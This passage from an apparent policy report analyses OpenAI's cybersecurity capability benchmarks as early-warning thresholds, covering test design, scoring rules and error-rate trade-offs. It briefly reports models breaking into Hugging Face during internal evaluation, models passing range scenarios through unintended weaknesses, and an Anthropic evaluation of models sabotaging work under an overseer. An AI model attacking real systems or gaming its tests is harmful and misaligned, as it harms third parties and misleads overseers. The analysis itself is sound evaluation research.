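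In the standard version, the model receives the goal, access to its starting point and common hacking tools. It doesn't know where the weaknesses are, so it has to explore the network, make a plan and combine several weaknesses in a workable order. This is the main difference from a CTF. In a CTF puzzle about a faulty program, the model is told to analyse that program, whereas in one range scenario it has to work out for itself that a program on the network is worth analysing.

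OpenAI also tested o3 and o4-mini on versions of the scenarios that included hints or part of the solution's code, and recorded how far each model got. Neither model could complete either scenario alone or with hints, but both did well with the code. Testing with different levels of help showed how much the models needed, which a pass/fail result alone would not have shown.

OpenAI considers the range much more realistic than a CTF but identifies two shortcomings. The range's networks don't represent a hardened target, where defences and monitoring could interrupt an intruder. They also lack the distracting details that build up over years of use and make the best route harder to spot. One scenario added in February 2026 partly addresses the first shortcoming with automated detection rules that temporarily cut off a model's access if it sets off too many alarms at once. A human security team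 could do much more, such as investigating the alarms and removing the intruder permanently.

### What a canary needs

Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest tests that are practical to run, are a useful standard for judging less demanding ones. Karnofsky sketched two for cybersecurity. In the first, experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use a model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part, as professional penetration testers do, and try to match the past achievements of top-tier programmes. The second would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and check whether the researchers found and exploited flaws at a much higher rate. Both tests involve people working with a model, which none of OpenAI's three benchmarks does.

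A cheaper test can serve as a canary for such results if it measures a skill that the harm requires and models are likely to pass it before they can cause the harm. Current scores must also leave room for improvement, the answers must not be in the model's training data, and the test must be cheap enough for developers to run on every release. The table rates the three benchmarks against these requirements as of February 2026.

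| Requirement | Professional CTFs | Cyber Range | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures a required skill | Partly; some puzzles are remote from real attacks | Mostly | Partly; only one type of target |
| Comes before the harm | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| Room above current scores | Some | Some; 3 of 15 scenarios unsolved | Little |
| Answers outside training data | Doubtful | Likely | Doubtful |
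| Cheap enough for every release | Yes | Yes, once built | Yes |

The CTFs may be harder than some of the attacks they are used to predict. Many real intruders get in with stolen passwords or old flaws, and a model that fails at professional cryptography puzzles might still help with a very damaging attack of that kind. If so, failing the CTFs is weaker evidence of safety than OpenAI's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" implies. The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can deceive people, although phishing is one of the seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues selected as representative. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recognised that the company's view of cyber harm might be too narrow, and in November 2025 it recommended exploring ways to evaluate such harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

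The Cyber Range should give an early warning, because a model should be able to cross its artificially tidy, mostly undefended network well before it can cross a cluttered, actively defended one. But OpenAI waits for a model to pass all three benchmarks, so the slowest skill to develop determines when the warning comes. The model also works alone in these tests, so a skilled person using it might become dangerous while it still fails them.

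CVE-Bench was close to saturation, which the Frontier Model Forum defines as the point at which scores are so high that a benchmark can no longer detect meaningful improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and its predecessor 87 percent, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. Saturation matters less for a canary threshold than for a ranking of models, because the threshold only has to detect that a model has crossed it. But a saturated test can't give warning of the next level, Critical, which requires harder tests. In November, the Safety Advisory Group had already recommended making the cyber evaluations harder.

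Public tests raise the opposite worry, that a model will pass too easily. OpenAI's CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from catalogued flaws, are both public. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may solve some CTFs because they saw the solutions during training. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported CTF results only for models without web access, so that they couldn't look up the answers, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned. The company has done better in biology, where it uses unpublished questions and laboratory protocols that aren't available online. Of the cyber benchmarks, only the Cyber Range, which was built internally, has comparable protection.

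All three benchmarks are practical to run repeatedly, which is the easiest requirement to meet. The range scenarios require 240 long runs (16 trials of each of 15 scenarios), and OpenAI has to build and repair the networks, but this is still much easier than recruiting penetration testers for every new model.

The Cyber Range is therefore the strongest canary of the three. Its main weakness is a shortage of defenders, which makes it more likely to trigger too early than too late. CVE-Bench is most useful when a model fails it, because a model that can't reliably exploit straightforward web flaws is unlikely to operate reliably against harder targets. The CTFs are the hardest to justify, because they are public and don't closely match the skill they represent.

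### General capability as a first trigger

A developer could also start with a broad measure of ability and run specialised cyber tests only on models that exceed it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests doing this in two stages. The developer would first use the computing power used in training to identify models that deserve attention, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable in ways that matter to the risk. A policy text on the website of METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, has a similar structure. A developer relies on low-cost evaluations while its models remain below a "general capability threshold", meaning that they trail the most advanced AI systems, and must carry out more thorough evaluations once they pass it.

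OpenAI's experience gives this approach some support. The company attributed much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's improvement in cybersecurity to a general skill, staying coherent through long tasks. The model could condense its earlier work and continue past its usual context limit, which helped it try many different lines of attack. A general test of long tasks might have predicted that improvement.

But a general trigger gives a frontier company little information, because nearly every major model it builds will exceed the trigger. It could also miss a smaller model trained specifically for hacking. General scores are reasonable for choosing which models to test, but they are a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous. Most of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore compare test results with thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities.

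Developers sometimes blur the distinction. The Frontier Model Forum's list of cyber benchmarks cited by its members includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems. According to the list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite it, but only OpenAI cites CVE-Bench. With so few tests in common, it is hard to compare one company's warnings with another's.

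### Unpublished challenges and safety cases

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided challenges with public answers by using unpublished ones from Irregular. Each challenge tests at least one of the bottleneck skills they had identified. Some confine the model to a single machine or service, some require it to evade detection, and others give it a broader goal on a simulated network. Most were medium or hard, which left models plenty of room to improve in 2025. The set also placed more emphasis on avoiding detection, which the team thought other evaluations often neglected.

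This selection is less prone to contamination than OpenAI's CTFs and more closely linked to real attacks. However, outsiders can't inspect the challenges, so they have to trust the developer and the supplier about what success means. OpenAI has Irregular test its models on the same three broad types of challenge, but reports the results as an external evaluation, separate from its three canary benchmarks.

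*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a more explicit way of choosing tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. The template covers arguments from inability, which claim that a model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards.

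The developer turns a general claim into a measurable one in three steps. It first describes specific risks, each consisting of an attacker, a type of harmful activity and a target. For example, a model might help a technically competent non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each activity, with separate sets of CTFs for discovering flaws and for exploiting them. Finally, it measures the performance of either the model alone or people using it. The measurable claim might be that the model scored no higher than apprentices on the discovery tasks.

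Goemans and colleagues' template requires the developer to justify each step of its argument. The developer can treat failure on a set of tasks as evidence that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real activity, and it has to support that assumption with expert opinion or baseline experiments. The template also includes "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. OpenAI lists its benchmarks' limitations but doesn't publish comparable evidence that failing them predicts failure in a real operation.

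OpenAI looked for skills common to severe attacks and kept only professional CTFs, whereas the template by Goemans and colleagues starts with the *easiest* ways of causing unacceptable harm. UK AISI, the government institute whose researchers helped write the template, explains that a model incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones. Starting with the easiest attacks is better for ruling out danger, because a model can fail a hard test and still be capable of simpler harmful attacks.

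However, the tasks that are hardest for people aren't always the hardest for models. The version of Gemini that Rodriguez and colleagues tested failed half of the easy challenges but solved one of the hard ones. A developer that tested only the easiest risks could miss a model with an unusual strength. Goemans and colleagues also accept that no list of known risks can cover entirely new kinds of attack. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a rapid response plan. A canary threshold needs similar support because it can only warn of dangers that somebody thought to test for.

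### How changing the test changes the canary

A pass mark is meaningful only for the set of tasks it was chosen for. In July 2025, OpenAI reworked its CTF collection by adding recent challenges, balancing the types across difficulty levels and removing tasks that were trivial or tested nothing meaningful, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. On the old set, o3 solved 59 percent of the professional challenges in April 2025. In August, Axios reported a CTF score of 27 percent for GPT-5, a newer and generally stronger model. The harder set probably explains much of that apparent decline. If the same 50 percent pass mark had been used for both sets, it would have signalled danger for o3 but not for GPT-5.

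The Cyber Range has changed even more, growing from two scenarios to five in August 2025, nine in November, and fifteen by February 2026, four of them new. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the eleven older scenarios, or 82 percent, but failed all four new ones, which lowered its score to 60 percent. If the threshold were, hypothetically, 80 percent, the model would have crossed it on the older scenarios but not on the full list. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 91 percent on the older scenarios and 80 percent on the full list.

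Missing results can have the same effect. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking a combined score of 47 percent, or seven passes out of fifteen scenarios, but reported no results for that model on the four new ones. Its score on the other eleven was 64 percent. Repairs to a scenario can also affect results. OpenAI fixed an unintended weakness in one older scenario, which may be why its table shows GPT-5.2-Codex passing that scenario and the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex failing it.

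An entirely different test can reverse the result. OpenAI's benchmarks showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max well ahead of earlier models, but on Irregular's challenges it was level with GPT-5 or slightly behind, perhaps because Irregular hadn't made full use of the model's ability to condense its work. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 range scenarios but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations under realistic constraints. If OpenAI had chosen CyScenarioBench to represent end-to-end automation, the model would have failed that part of the canary.

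OpenAI had good reasons to change its benchmarks, since easy tasks lose their value as models improve and the new range scenarios covered defences that the old ones lacked. But adding harder tasks while keeping the same percentage as the pass mark makes the canary less sensitive. A developer can guard against that by separately reporting results on a fixed core of old tasks, running earlier models on every new task, and resetting the pass mark whenever the list changes. OpenAI did part of this in February by running two earlier models on the new scenarios and publishing a result for each one, which makes these comparisons possible.

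## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

Two rates describe how well a canary threshold works. Its *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that cross it, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless models that cross it. Here, a model is "dangerous" if it has the capability in the written description and "harmless" if it doesn't. OpenAI's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" concerns both rates. If excelling on all three tests is necessary for a model to be High, every High model crosses the threshold, so the sensitivity is 100 percent. If excelling isn't sufficient, some models below High also cross, so the false-alarm rate is above zero. OpenAI's February report gave no figure for either rate.

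### Why moving the pass mark trades one error for the other

Lowering a pass mark flags more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and a certain pass mark flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones. Raising the mark until it flags only 10 percent of harmless models reduces the share of dangerous models flagged to 81 percent. Lowering it enough to flag 99 percent of dangerous models also flags 56 percent of harmless ones. No pass mark on this test can flag 99 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of harmless ones, because some harmless models outscore some dangerous ones.

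A test that separates the two groups' scores more widely would ease this trade-off. If the gap between their average scores were 40 percent wider, a sensitivity of 95 percent would come with a false-alarm rate of about 8 percent instead of 30. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends one such improvement, recording gradual progress (for example, through milestones within a task) instead of only a pass or fail. Two models that fail to steal the data on an emulated network get the same pass/fail score, even if one never left the first machine and the other failed at the last step. Repeating a test reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong skill.

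### What a warning is worth

In **Illustration C**, a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 10 percent are dangerous. The canary has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. All these numbers are invented.

| | Cross the threshold | Don't cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless models | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

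Of the 365 models that cross the threshold, 95 are dangerous, so crossing raises the probability of danger from 10 to 26 percent. Of the 635 that don't cross, 5 are dangerous, so not crossing lowers it to 0.8 percent. This canary is therefore good at ruling out danger but poor at confirming it. In the terms of OpenAI's framework, it has 95 percent recall but only 26 percent precision.

Anthropic (2026) described the same asymmetry when it revised its safety policy in February. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to act. A 26 percent chance of danger may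 be plenty to justify a company's precautions with its own product, but far too little to convince a legislature to regulate an industry.

How useful a warning is also depends on the *prior*, the chance of danger before the test. With a prior of 1 percent, a crossing in Illustration C would raise the chance of danger to only 3 percent. With a prior of 50 percent, it would raise the chance to 76 percent, and a model that didn't cross would still have a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. As models improve, a test that can rule out danger one year may fail to do so the next. By December 2025, when OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, a prior of 10 percent was probably too low.

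### When a warning justifies action

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. A developer who applies safeguards risks paying *C* for nothing, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. A developer who doesn't apply them risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as saying

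*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar for applying safeguards is a 1/21, or about 5 percent, chance that the model is dangerous. In Illustration C, that chance is 26 percent after a crossing and 0.8 percent without one, so the developer should apply the safeguards after a crossing and can leave them off otherwise. Being unable to rule out danger can be a good reason to act, even when the model is probably not dangerous, provided the remaining chance is above the bar.

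The rule also shows when a test is useless. At a cost ratio of 1 to 20, the canary in Illustration C affects the decision only if the prior is between about 1.6 and 41 percent. Below that range, the safeguards aren't justified even if the model crosses the threshold. Above it, they are justified even if the model scores low, so the developer might as well skip the test and apply them to every new model.

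#### The cost of a false alarm

Much of *C* falls on defenders. Security teams routinely do vulnerability research and large-scale scanning, but OpenAI classes both as "high-risk dual use", the kind of activity its High safeguards are meant to restrict. The Frontier Model Forum therefore tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding how to manage these capabilities.

Some of those benefits are already measurable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A false alarm that delayed such tools would leave flaws unpatched for longer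 without making anyone safer.

The staff time lost to a false alarm is a smaller drawback, but not a trivial one. OpenAI said its cyber safeguards took months of intensive work across several teams.

False alarms also make later warnings less credible, and that harm is harder to estimate. In Illustration C, about three in four warnings are false, and a team that has seen several false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next warning. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list this among the barriers to effective testing. They expect staff on a tight deadline to dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

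A developer can lower *C*, the harm done by a false alarm, by designing the response well. OpenAI's trusted-access programme is supposed to let verified defenders keep the advanced capabilities. If the programme halved *C*, the bar would fall from about 5 percent to 2.4 percent, and the company could justify a more sensitive canary.

#### The cost of a miss

A miss means releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards meant for it. Its cost, *M*, is the expected damage those safeguards would have prevented. This is less than the full cost of a catastrophe because most such releases wouldn't lead to one, and safeguards wouldn't prevent every attack. Suppose an unguarded High model adds a 1% chance of a $200 billion attack that safeguards would have stopped. Then *M* is about $2 billion, and if a false alarm costs $100 million, the ratio of its cost to *M* is 1 to 20. Karnofsky applies a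 similar test to whole categories of danger, asking whether precautions would reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including delays to beneficial uses.

AI Lab Watch gives a reason to think that *M* is modest. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. This argument is reasonable for conspicuous crimes such as ransomware but weaker for espionage, where the attacker tries to go unnoticed. It doesn't apply to a model whose files anyone can download, or to harm done by the model itself before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in an internal evaluation, so there was no product to withdraw.

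The two costs also fall on different people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, notes that when a threshold triggers an audit, stakeholders will differ over whether they more readily tolerate needless audits or dangerous companies that escape scrutiny. With a canary threshold, the developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm in lost sales and delays, while most victims of a miss would be people outside the company. Suppose a developer bears all of *C* but only a tenth of *M*. A ratio of 1 to 20 for society becomes 1 to 2 for the company, and the bar rises from 5 to 33 percent. A company that followed only its own interests would then ignore the warning in Illustration C, so the formula's result depends largely on who fills in the costs.

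### Combining several tests

Most developers run more than one test and need a rule for combining the results. The table below assumes three tests, each as good as the one in Illustration C, whose errors are independent, so a harmless model that crosses one threshold is no more or less likely to cross the others. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger without one | Cost per 1,000 models |
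|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% | 370 |
| All three crossed | 86% | 2.7% | 78% | 1.6% | 310 |
| At least two crossed | 99% | 22% | 34% | 0.1% | 209 |
| Any one crossed | over 99.9% | 66% | 14% | under 0.01% | 592 |

If a model must cross all three thresholds to trigger an alarm, the sensitivities multiply to about 0.86 (0.95³) and the false-alarm rates to 0.027 (0.3³). If crossing any one is enough, the chances of not crossing multiply instead, so the alarm misses almost no dangerous models but goes off for about two in three harmless ones.

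On these numbers, requiring all three gives a lower expected loss than relying on one test, and this would hold until a miss was about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule of two out of three does better still. If a developer wants to require all three and keep an overall sensitivity of 95 percent, each test has to catch more than 98 percent of dangerous models.

#### Why correlated scores weaken both effects

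The test results are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model takes every test, usually with similar tools and prompts, and a general skill such as staying coherent over a long task helps with all of them. Poor elicitation lowers every score. If solutions to public benchmarks have leaked into the training data, several scores may rise together.

Suppose that 20 percent of harmless models program well enough to cross all three thresholds, and that each of the others has an independent 12.5 percent chance of crossing each one. Each test still has a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, but requiring all three crossings now gives a rate of 20 percent, compared with 2.7 percent if the results were independent. Suppose also that poor elicitation makes 4 percent of dangerous models fail every test, and that the other misses occur independently on each test. Acting on any one crossing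 would then miss 4 percent of dangerous models, compared with about one in 8,000 under full independence. A crossing of all three would raise the chance of danger to 34 percent, rather than 78 percent. If the three results always agreed, the second and third tests would add no information.

Scores on OpenAI's own tests don't always rise together. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of Cyber Range scenarios passed rose from 53 to 80 percent, while the result on professional capture-the-flag challenges didn't change. GPT-5.3-Codex also did far better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on the Cyber Range, but on network-attack challenges from Irregular, an outside supplier, it succeeded 86 percent of the time and the older model 100 percent. Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software, which may explain the reversal. Even so, a second tester with its own tasks and tools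 probably adds more information than a fourth test run by the same team in the same way.

#### Testing in stages

A developer can also run a quick, sensitive canary first, then a slower, more exact study on only the models that cross it, as OpenAI does in principle with its deep dives. Suppose the follow-up study catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Of the 365 models that crossed in Illustration C, it would flag 99, and 86 percent of those would be dangerous. A model among the 266 it cleared would have a 3.6 percent chance of being dangerous, just under the 5 percent bar, so the developer could lift the safeguards for those models.

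In Google's testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the level of uplift that Google considers critical, according to company safety documentation reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The same had been true of Gemini 3 Pro. Google kept its precautions in place anyway, which makes sense if they impose little burden.

### An "or" in the definition and an "and" in the canary

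The analysis so far assumes that every dangerous model is equally likely to cross each threshold. That assumption is doubtful, because a model can meet OpenAI's definition of High by either of two routes but must pass all three tests to trigger the canary. A model that is good at finding exploits but poor at navigating unfamiliar networks can therefore qualify as High without triggering the canary, because it fails the Cyber Range.

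The canary can miss many more dangerous models even if only some of them are of this type. Suppose half are, and that these have a 20 percent chance of passing the range but pass the other two tests as often as before. The sensitivity of the all-three rule falls from 86 to 52 percent, and a model that sets off no alarm has a 5.2 percent chance of being dangerous. That is above the 5 percent bar that applies when a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the canary can no longer rule out danger. A two-out-of-three rule would still catch 96 percent of the dangerous models. It would also raise false alarms on 22 percent of the harmless ones, but the total harm from both kinds of error would be less than a third as high.

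OpenAI responds that every severe incident it studied required all three skills. If this holds for all severe attacks, the "or" makes no practical difference, because a model that can cause severe harm by discovering vulnerabilities will also have the other two skills.

The answer has some force for a model acting alone, because a flaw does no damage until somebody uses it, and the model would have to do everything itself. But the inference fails when people supply the skills the model lacks. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder up to a gate. A state agency may already have experienced operators, infrastructure and money, and lack only a steady supply of exploits. A model that supplied those exploits would complete the ladder, even if it did the operators' jobs badly.

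The historical record is also a weak guide to the harms that OpenAI most wants to prevent. Its criteria limit these to harms that the tools of about 2021 couldn't produce at the same scale or cost, so past attacks without AI can't be examples of them. OpenAI notes in the framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. An attacker with thousands of new exploits might not need the patience and consistency that earlier attackers needed to make full use of a few.

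OpenAI also doesn't report how many incidents it studied. If it studied thirteen, as many as Rodriguez and colleagues examined, and all of them required all three skills, the share of severe attacks that don't could still be as high as 21 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That calculation assumes a random sample, which OpenAI's surely was not, since the attacks that investigators can reconstruct in detail are mostly the famous ones.

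OpenAI's incident study therefore supports using the three skills as a checklist for a fully autonomous attacker, but not treating failure on one test as proof that a model is below High. The Safety Advisory Group could still rate a model High on other evidence after a failed test, but someone would have to notice the unusual model without an alarm.

A canary for each route would fit the definition better. Karnofsky proposed separate tripwires for the two dangers, one for a dramatic boost to the operations of a moderately resourced state programme and another for much faster discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws. OpenAI came close to this division in explaining its February decision. It treated the Cyber Range results as evidence about end-to-end automation and cited the other two benchmarks when discussing vulnerability discovery. OpenAI's Critical threshold, one level up, also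 needs separate canaries because a model can reach it by either of two routes.

A more lenient rule might have changed the timing too. OpenAI named only one shortfall for GPT-5.2-Codex, in operational consistency. If that model passed the other two tests, a rule that required passing only two of the three would have raised the alarm one release earlier.

Another option is to test whole tasks instead of combining measures of separate skills. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, recalled that a team at Anthropic had tried to define danger as a certain level of hacking plus certain levels of planning and social engineering. The result was "really a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend the arguments. It switched to realistic tasks in which a model tried to sabotage someone's work while an overseer looked for suspicious behaviour. The team then used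 the results to simulate a year of deployment, with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to a threshold. Duvenaud admitted that this still didn't settle where the threshold should be, but testing whole tasks at least avoids having to decide how much planning makes up for a lack of hacking skill.

### Why nobody knows the real error rates

The calculations above use invented rates because a limited search of the research literature found no published estimate of the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of a dangerous-capability test.

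The closest work is the theoretical model by Bova and colleagues. They place danger on a single scale and assume a range of tests, each aimed at a particular level. A function *r*(*y*) describes how densely and reliably the tests cover danger level *y*. If a model's true level is *y*ₜ and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance that no test reveals the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

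The chance of a miss shrinks as a model moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster where testing is dense. In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With fairly weak but even testing, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10 percent. It rises to 40 percent if testing thins out above level 6, and exceeds 80 percent if the developer also sets the threshold above that level. A canary therefore needs good tests above the threshold as well as below it, so that if one test misses the crossing, another can detect it soon afterwards.

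Bova and colleagues' model covers only half of OpenAI's trade-off, because it assumes that there are no false positives, which they accept is unrealistic. They also leave open how to handle several related measures of danger, which is the question that the "and" and the "or" raise. They looked at real evaluations of AI models but didn't try to infer the sensitivity of the tests, which they concluded would be hard.

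A threshold's sensitivity is hard to measure, partly because there are so few models. To measure a sensitivity of about 95 percent to within 5 percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 70 models known to be dangerous. As of February 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed any model as High in cybersecurity. Successive models from one company also resemble each other too closely to count as separate cases, and the tests change between releases.

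There is also no agreement on which models are dangerous. Doctors can check a cancer screening test against a biopsy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no equivalent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Experience after release is a poor substitute, because if a company applies safeguards and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Careful experiments could help, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biological risk and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

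False alarms are easier to study than missed dangers. Developers can run today's tests on older models that the public has used for years without a severe incident, and count how many cross the threshold. But even if ten such models all stayed below it, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Old, weak models are also the least likely to set off a false alarm. Models just short of the dangerous capability are the informative cases, but developers have the most trouble classifying them.

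## Setting the pass mark

Because nobody knows how often these tests miss dangerous models, a developer can't calculate the best pass mark and has to justify its choice another way. It could base the mark on human experts' scores, the score of an earlier model it judged safe, or expert opinion about which tasks matter. It could also estimate the score at which a model becomes dangerous and set the mark below that.

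### Where the number comes from

The clearest example is TroubleshootingBench, the biology test for which OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4 percent, as the pass mark. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, with three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test.

An expert baseline makes a score easier to interpret, because a model that matches skilled people can plausibly replace some of their help. But this baseline depends on only 12 people, and the 80th percentile of 12 scores is close to the third best. If the 12 were a random sample of qualified scientists, the one who came third could rank anywhere from about the 52nd to the 94th percentile of the profession.

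The result also depends on which experts the developer chooses and how it combines their scores, as OpenAI's biology tests show.

| Biology test | Human comparison | Human score | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | Median specialist | 22.1% | All above |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max above, at 40%, if refusals count as correct |
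| Published laboratory protocols | Median of 19 experts; their consensus | 42%; 54% | GPT-5.3-Codex below both |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | Expert consensus | 80% | GPT-5.3-Codex above only if refusals count as correct |

A model score of 48 percent on the published protocols would be above the median expert's score but below the consensus score. On the hands-on knowledge test, GPT-5.3-Codex scores above the experts only if refusals count as correct, which is how OpenAI counts them.

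OpenAI's written results for its cybersecurity tests include no human baseline, and a fair one would be hard to produce. Security experts specialise, so someone who excels at cryptography may be unable to break into a web application. A model also gets 16 attempts at each hacking puzzle, while a human expert would normally get one long attempt. Even a fair comparison would show only that the model matches certain people on certain puzzles, not how many more operations an attacker could run with it.

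Using an earlier model as the reference avoids some of these problems. If the public has used a model for months without severe harm, a new model with similar scores is probably no more dangerous. In November 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score on the CTF challenges with its earlier models' scores as well as with its threshold. But small increases can add up. If each of five releases scores 4 points more than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the original reference. A developer can prevent this by always comparing new models with the same old one. It also has to ask whether the old model lacked dangerous capabilities or had them but was kept from causing harm by safeguards.

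The third method relies on experts to decide which tasks matter. OpenAI's combined score for the Cyber Range weights every scenario equally, so a basic exercise in gaining extra privileges counts as much as one in evading detection. Experts could instead name a few scenarios that a dangerous model would have to solve. They would need to do this before seeing any results, because afterwards they could easily decide that the unsolved scenarios were the important ones.

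OpenAI used a more direct method than any of these for one of its safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex has a filter that detects conversations about cybersecurity, and OpenAI chose a cut-off that caught at least 90 percent of the relevant examples in a labelled collection. A developer can't set a canary threshold that way because nobody has a labelled collection of dangerous models.

### Three ways to count a success

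A pass mark of 80 percent means little unless the reader knows how points are awarded, and OpenAI awards them differently in each of its three cybersecurity tests.

For the CTF challenges, OpenAI runs the model 16 times on each puzzle and reports pass@12. The usual estimate is the chance that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include at least one success. If only one run succeeded, the model gets 75 percent of the credit for that puzzle. Two successes earn 95 percent, and three earn more than 99 percent. OpenAI says it takes the measure over the "best set" of runs but doesn't explain the term. If it picks the 12 most successful runs, a single success earns full credit.

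For CVE-Bench, the set of web-application flaws, OpenAI runs each of the 34 tasks three times and reports pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. For the Cyber Range, one success in 16 runs is enough to pass a scenario.

The table shows the average credit for a task under each rule, depending on how often the model solves it.

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 (CVE-Bench) | Pass@12 (CTFs) | At least one success in 16 (Cyber Range) |
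|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 25% | 25% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last two rules measure whether a model can do something at all, while pass@1 measures how dependably it does it. A model that failed nine out of ten attempts at every range scenario would be expected to pass about 12 of the 15, which is how many GPT-5.3-Codex passed. A model that always solved 12 scenarios and never solved the other three would get the same score. A combined pass rate can't distinguish these two models, though they would present very different dangers.

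Results from Irregular show the difference. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), Irregular reported that the model had solved 5 of the 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage operations, with an average success rate of 11 percent. Counting every challenge the model ever solved gives 45 percent. Both figures are accurate, but only the second would reach a pass mark of 30 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that performance fell in long scenarios that required sustained logical coherence, which fits the low average.

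The right rule depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can try a thousand times unnoticed, so peak performance matters most. An intruder in a monitored network may get only one chance. OpenAI's lenient rule for the range is still reasonable for a canary, because 16 failures are much better evidence of inability than one. They aren't proof, however, because a model that solves a scenario 17 percent of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about one test out of 20.

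The choice of pass@1 for CVE-Bench is harder to defend, since OpenAI uses this test to measure consistency. A score of 90 percent could mean that the model succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, or that it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the rest. Counting only the tasks that a model solves in all three runs would distinguish these cases, because the score would be about 73 percent in the first case and about 90 percent in the second.

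Scoring rules also have to cover cases where a model solves a scenario in an unintended way. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got through one range scenario by exploiting an unintended weakness, and OpenAI recorded a partial pass. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published a month later, lists the same model as failing that scenario but GPT-5.2-Codex as passing it, also by an unintended route. OpenAI may have rerun the scenario or changed its rule. With 11 scenarios, changing one result from a fail to a pass raises the pass rate by about 9 percentage points.

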